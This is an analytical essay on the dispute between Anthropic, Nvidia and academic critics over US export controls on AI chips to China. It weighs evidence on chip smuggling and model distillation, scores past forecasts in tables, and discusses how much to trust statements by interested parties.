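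None of this shows that anyone is wrong, and people with a stake in a subject often know it best. But their claims are less informative, because they would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose a chip company would deny smuggling 95 percent of the time if it was happening and 99 percent of the time if it was not. Someone who began with even odds should raise the chance of no smuggling only from 50 to 51 percent after hearing the denial. By contrast, evidence that others can check, such as a shipping record, is equally useful whether a competitor or a professor publishes it.

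Anthropic and Nvidia argued in spring 2025 about the smuggling of AI chips into China. Anthropic cited two customs cases. In one, Hong Kong officers found 70 graphics cards packed with live lobsters, and in the other, a woman hid 202 processors under a false pregnant belly. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". Both companies had a stake in the dispute. Anthropic was right that AI chips were being smuggled, but the woman's processors were ordinary Intel ones, so her case was poor evidence of that.

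### Facts, forecasts and advice

Anthropic's *2028* paper gives good evidence of smuggling, but it forecasts a 12-to-24-month lead without a supporting calculation and bases three requests to the government on that forecast. The forecast is easier to examine alongside a July 2026 statement by Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, who put the American lead at six to nine months. He said it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

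If Chhabra is right, stopping distillation would by itself produce a lead in the range promised in the paper, without any new chip controls. Anthropic could reply that a shortage of chips also makes distillation harder. Chhabra's estimate concerns a hypothetical world without distillation, but it could still be tested. If American companies block distillation and the lead stays at six months, he overestimated its importance.

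The White House agrees with Anthropic about distillation. In July its top science official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to build Kimi and said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Their agreement may not be independent confirmation, because much of the evidence about who distilled Claude must come from Anthropic's own account records.

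In Taipei, Huang observed that Nvidia had lost half the Chinese market and that China's researchers were still working, and concluded that "the export control was a failure". But the controls were meant to hold back China's AI, not protect Nvidia's market share. To show that they failed, he would have had to compare Chinese AI with what it would have been if Nvidia had sold freely. He also said that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up. If that effect were strong enough to defeat the policy, Huawei should have been catching up with Nvidia, but its share of the two companies' combined output has been falling.

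Nvidia's other argument is a version of the claim that compute sets norms. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, Huang says that selling abroad lets the rest of the world build on "American technology and standards". Anthropic also wants the world to use American technology, but would exclude China. China is a hard case for Huang's version because DeepSeek built its models on Nvidia chips, as he often points out, and still trained them to follow Beijing's line on Taiwan.

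Arbel and Tokson use "race" in two senses. They say the race isn't real because AI has no finish line, but they also warn that racing makes developers careless. These claims are compatible only if "race" means a contest someone can win in the first and haste in the second. Their title makes the argument sound stronger than it is, because developers can rush even when there is nothing to win.

Arbel and Tokson have a point about how loosely politicians talk of a race. When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Scott gave no date and did not define winning, so it is hard to imagine an event that would prove him wrong. Arbel and Tokson's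 own claim is easier to test. They argue that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's progress often helps its followers advance too, and they name stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips as exceptions. If American models pulled steadily further ahead for several years, AI would be another exception.

### How the dated claims have fared

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei made several predictions that people can now check. Huang is the best-known critic of the controls to have made checkable predictions of his own, starting that spring.

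| Claim | Who and when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will most likely arrive in 2026–2027 | Amodei, January 2025 | Not yet, with a year left |
| China's own chips will not compete with American ones any time soon | Amodei, January 2025 | Right so far: Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's on paper |
| Only briefly will several companies be able to make good reasoning models | Amodei, January 2025 | Wrong: many still can, including Chinese ones |
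| A million chips may be physically difficult to smuggle | Amodei, January 2025 | Probably too optimistic |
| There is no evidence of chip diversion | Huang, May 2025 | Wrong |
| China is "right behind" in AI | Huang, spring 2025 | Roughly right: months behind |
| The Chinese market will be worth $50 billion in 2026 | Huang, May 2025 | Hard to score, because both governments held back sales |
| China has "all the chips they need" | Huang, after the H200 approvals | Wrong: Tencent and others report shortages |

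The forecast about AI's arrival has caused the most argument. Ding asks why Anthropic's date moved from 2026 to 2028, and jokes that transformative AI is "always two years away from being two years away". The original texts only partly support him. Amodei gave a range that ended in December 2027. The *2028* paper describes the world in 2028, "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". If that includes arrival in 2027, the date has not moved. If Anthropic now expects them to arrive during 2028, Ding's joke is close to the truth, because the middle of Amodei's range was about two years away when he wrote, and the middle of 2028 was still about two years away 16 months later.

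Anthropic gave a more checkable version in March 2025, when it advised the White House on its AI plan. It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, Anthropic wrote on its website. The formal submission was more careful, saying only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic (2025) was addressing officials there, who might have held it to the date). The website listed four properties:

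- The ability to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The best models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but they have not shown the same ability in most other sciences.
- The use of every digital tool that an office worker has. AI agents can do much of this.
- Independent work on a problem for hours, days or weeks. Models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but are less dependable on longer ones.
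- Control of laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Some systems can do this, though it is far from routine.

This is a much better record than Ding's joke implies, though AI does not yet fully meet the standard set by Amodei's phrase "almost all humans at almost all things." Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than most forecasters, does not expect programming to be fully automated until 2028. Ding's own view, that AI may take ten years or more to affect national power, cannot be judged until the mid-2030s.

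Amodei and Huang both overstated how hard it is to smuggle chips, but for opposite reasons. Amodei needed to show that controls could work, so he argued that a million chips would be hard to move and that even $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide. Huang wanted to show that nobody was breaking the rules. In Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025), he said that Nvidia's hardware was too large to smuggle easily. His example was a Grace Blackwell system, which weighs nearly two tons, according to Fortune.

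Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis's figure is higher. A server with 72 Blackwell chips, as many as in the heaviest systems Huang was talking about, has reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Amodei was half right that the trade would be hard to hide, since prosecutors and analysts found a good deal of it, but only after the chips had moved.

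Huang's denial was false, but it may not have been a lie. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that he had lied repeatedly to the public and to investors. Nvidia says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal. Yet Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that in May 2025, the month of Huang's denial, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Whether Huang knew about the request matters for his reputation and perhaps in court. But someone deciding how far to trust Nvidia's next assurance needs to know only that its chief executive was wrong about something he had stated with certainty.

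Huang also played down the idea that China's armed forces would use Nvidia's chips, Butts reports in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*. CBS News, in *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026), found none of that earlier confidence in his House testimony. Anthropic says that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If so, work done on Nvidia chips has probably helped the military, even if it owns none of them.

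Each man's errors favour the policy he advocates. Amodei overestimated how quickly a chip shortage would shut out followers and how hard the controls would be to evade, and both errors make controls look more effective. Huang's worst errors make controls look unnecessary. A sensible correction would be to expect the policies in Anthropic's paper to gain less than 12 to 24 months, and to ignore Nvidia's assurances about where its chips go until someone else has checked them.

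### Statements against interest

A statement that hurts the speaker's case deserves more weight, because the speaker had a reason not to make it. The clearest example is Huang's 11-hour closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) describes this as the end of years of denials.

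Suppose an executive would admit diversion half the time if it had happened and 1 percent of the time if it had not. After hearing an admission, the same undecided person would go from thinking diversion 50 percent likely to thinking it 98 percent likely. Huang's admission was still narrow, because he did not say how many chips had reached China or whether Megaspeed had sent them, and prosecutors had already charged people with smuggling.

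Other statements only appear to go against the speaker's interests. Huang told Congress that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026). A year earlier, he had told reporters that Nvidia supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first. But only a month before that, he had been hoping to sell Blackwell chips to China (Fortune, 2025), and Nvidia could give Americans priority and still sell to China. An executive under investigation also has good reason to sound cooperative. His call for Supermicro to tighten its compliance (Tom's Hardware, *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust*) likewise did Nvidia little harm, since prosecutors had already charged Supermicro's co-founder.

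Anthropic's most useful statement of this kind is Jared Kaplan's remark that better algorithms drove most recent progress, which weakens the company's argument for controlling chips. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation of AI companies, comparing AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which governments regulate because they can kill people. His call is harder to interpret, because such rules would cost Anthropic money but could cost competitors more if Anthropic already did most of what the rules required. The company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was plainly expensive, so it is good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance, but it is not evidence about whether chip controls work.

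Some of the best evidence for the controls comes from Chinese companies, which want Washington to lift them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". Someone who wanted the controls gone would do better to call them useless, as Chinese officials and state media tend to. But the executive might have been making excuses for slow progress, so the remark is stronger evidence when combined with DeepSeek's similar complaints.

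Arbel and Tokson concede that an American lead is "worth having" and that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, which makes it harder for them to call the benefits of leading small and temporary. Disinterested authors can also be careless. Arbel and Tokson write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 "than the entire U.S. grid", but it added roughly 430 gigawatts, about a third of the American grid's capacity. They may have meant that China added more than the United States did that year, which is true.

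### What the advice leaves out, and what mistakes would cost

Anthropic's two scenarios omit the cases where controls fail to produce a lead and where China falls behind without them. Huang's argument assumes that Chinese companies will keep buying from Nvidia if Washington lets them, but Beijing kept out most of the approved H200 chips. He also says little about renting. If Chinese companies rented chips in data centres run by American firms, Nvidia would still sell the chips and Washington could cut off the Chinese customers later. Arbel and Tokson list pacing, safety standards and military agreements as alternatives to racing, but in their Lawfare article they take no position on whether to sell chips to China.

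If either company is wrong, the effects of following its advice would be hard to undo. If the United States sells China millions of chips and later regrets it, the chips will keep working for years. Withholding them may help create an independent Chinese chip industry that no later policy can remove. As Ding pointed out, this drawback of withholding chips matters more the longer AI takes to affect national power.

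The cost to Nvidia is easier to judge because the company has already borne it. Losing the Chinese market is expensive, but it has not stopped Nvidia from leading. Nvidia has argued that restricting its sales threatens American leadership in technology, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. But on Fox Business its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was discussing record quarterly earnings and a forecast that assumed no sales to China.

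Enforcing the existing law against smuggling is the part of Anthropic's advice that would do the least harm if the rest were wrong. Nvidia says it wants its partners to obey the law. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, reported after the December interview that Huang had softened his position on bills against smuggling.

| Test | Anthropic: tighten the controls | Nvidia: sell chips to China | Arbel and Tokson: the race isn't real |
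|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep description, forecast and advice apart? | Partly: strong evidence of smuggling supports an uncalculated forecast | No: it treats lost sales as proof that the controls failed | Partly: "race" means two different things |
| What would count against it? | A short lead even after smuggling and distillation stop | Huawei falling further behind under the controls, as it has so far | An American lead that grows for years |
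| How did earlier forecasts fare? | Good on Chinese chips, poor on smuggling, undecided on AI's arrival | Good on how close China's models are, poor on smuggling and shortages | Too recent to score |
| Who gains? | Anthropic, through weaker competitors and perhaps more chips | Nvidia, and the US government through its share of H200 revenue | Nobody obvious, apart from the authors' reputations |
| What does it leave out? | Controls that fail, and a China that falls behind anyway | Beijing's refusal to buy, and renting as a substitute for sales | Whether to sell chips to China |
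| What if it is wrong? | China may build an independent chip industry sooner | China keeps chips that Washington cannot recall | The United States loses some of its lead: about two months under a rule like Amodei's waiting period |
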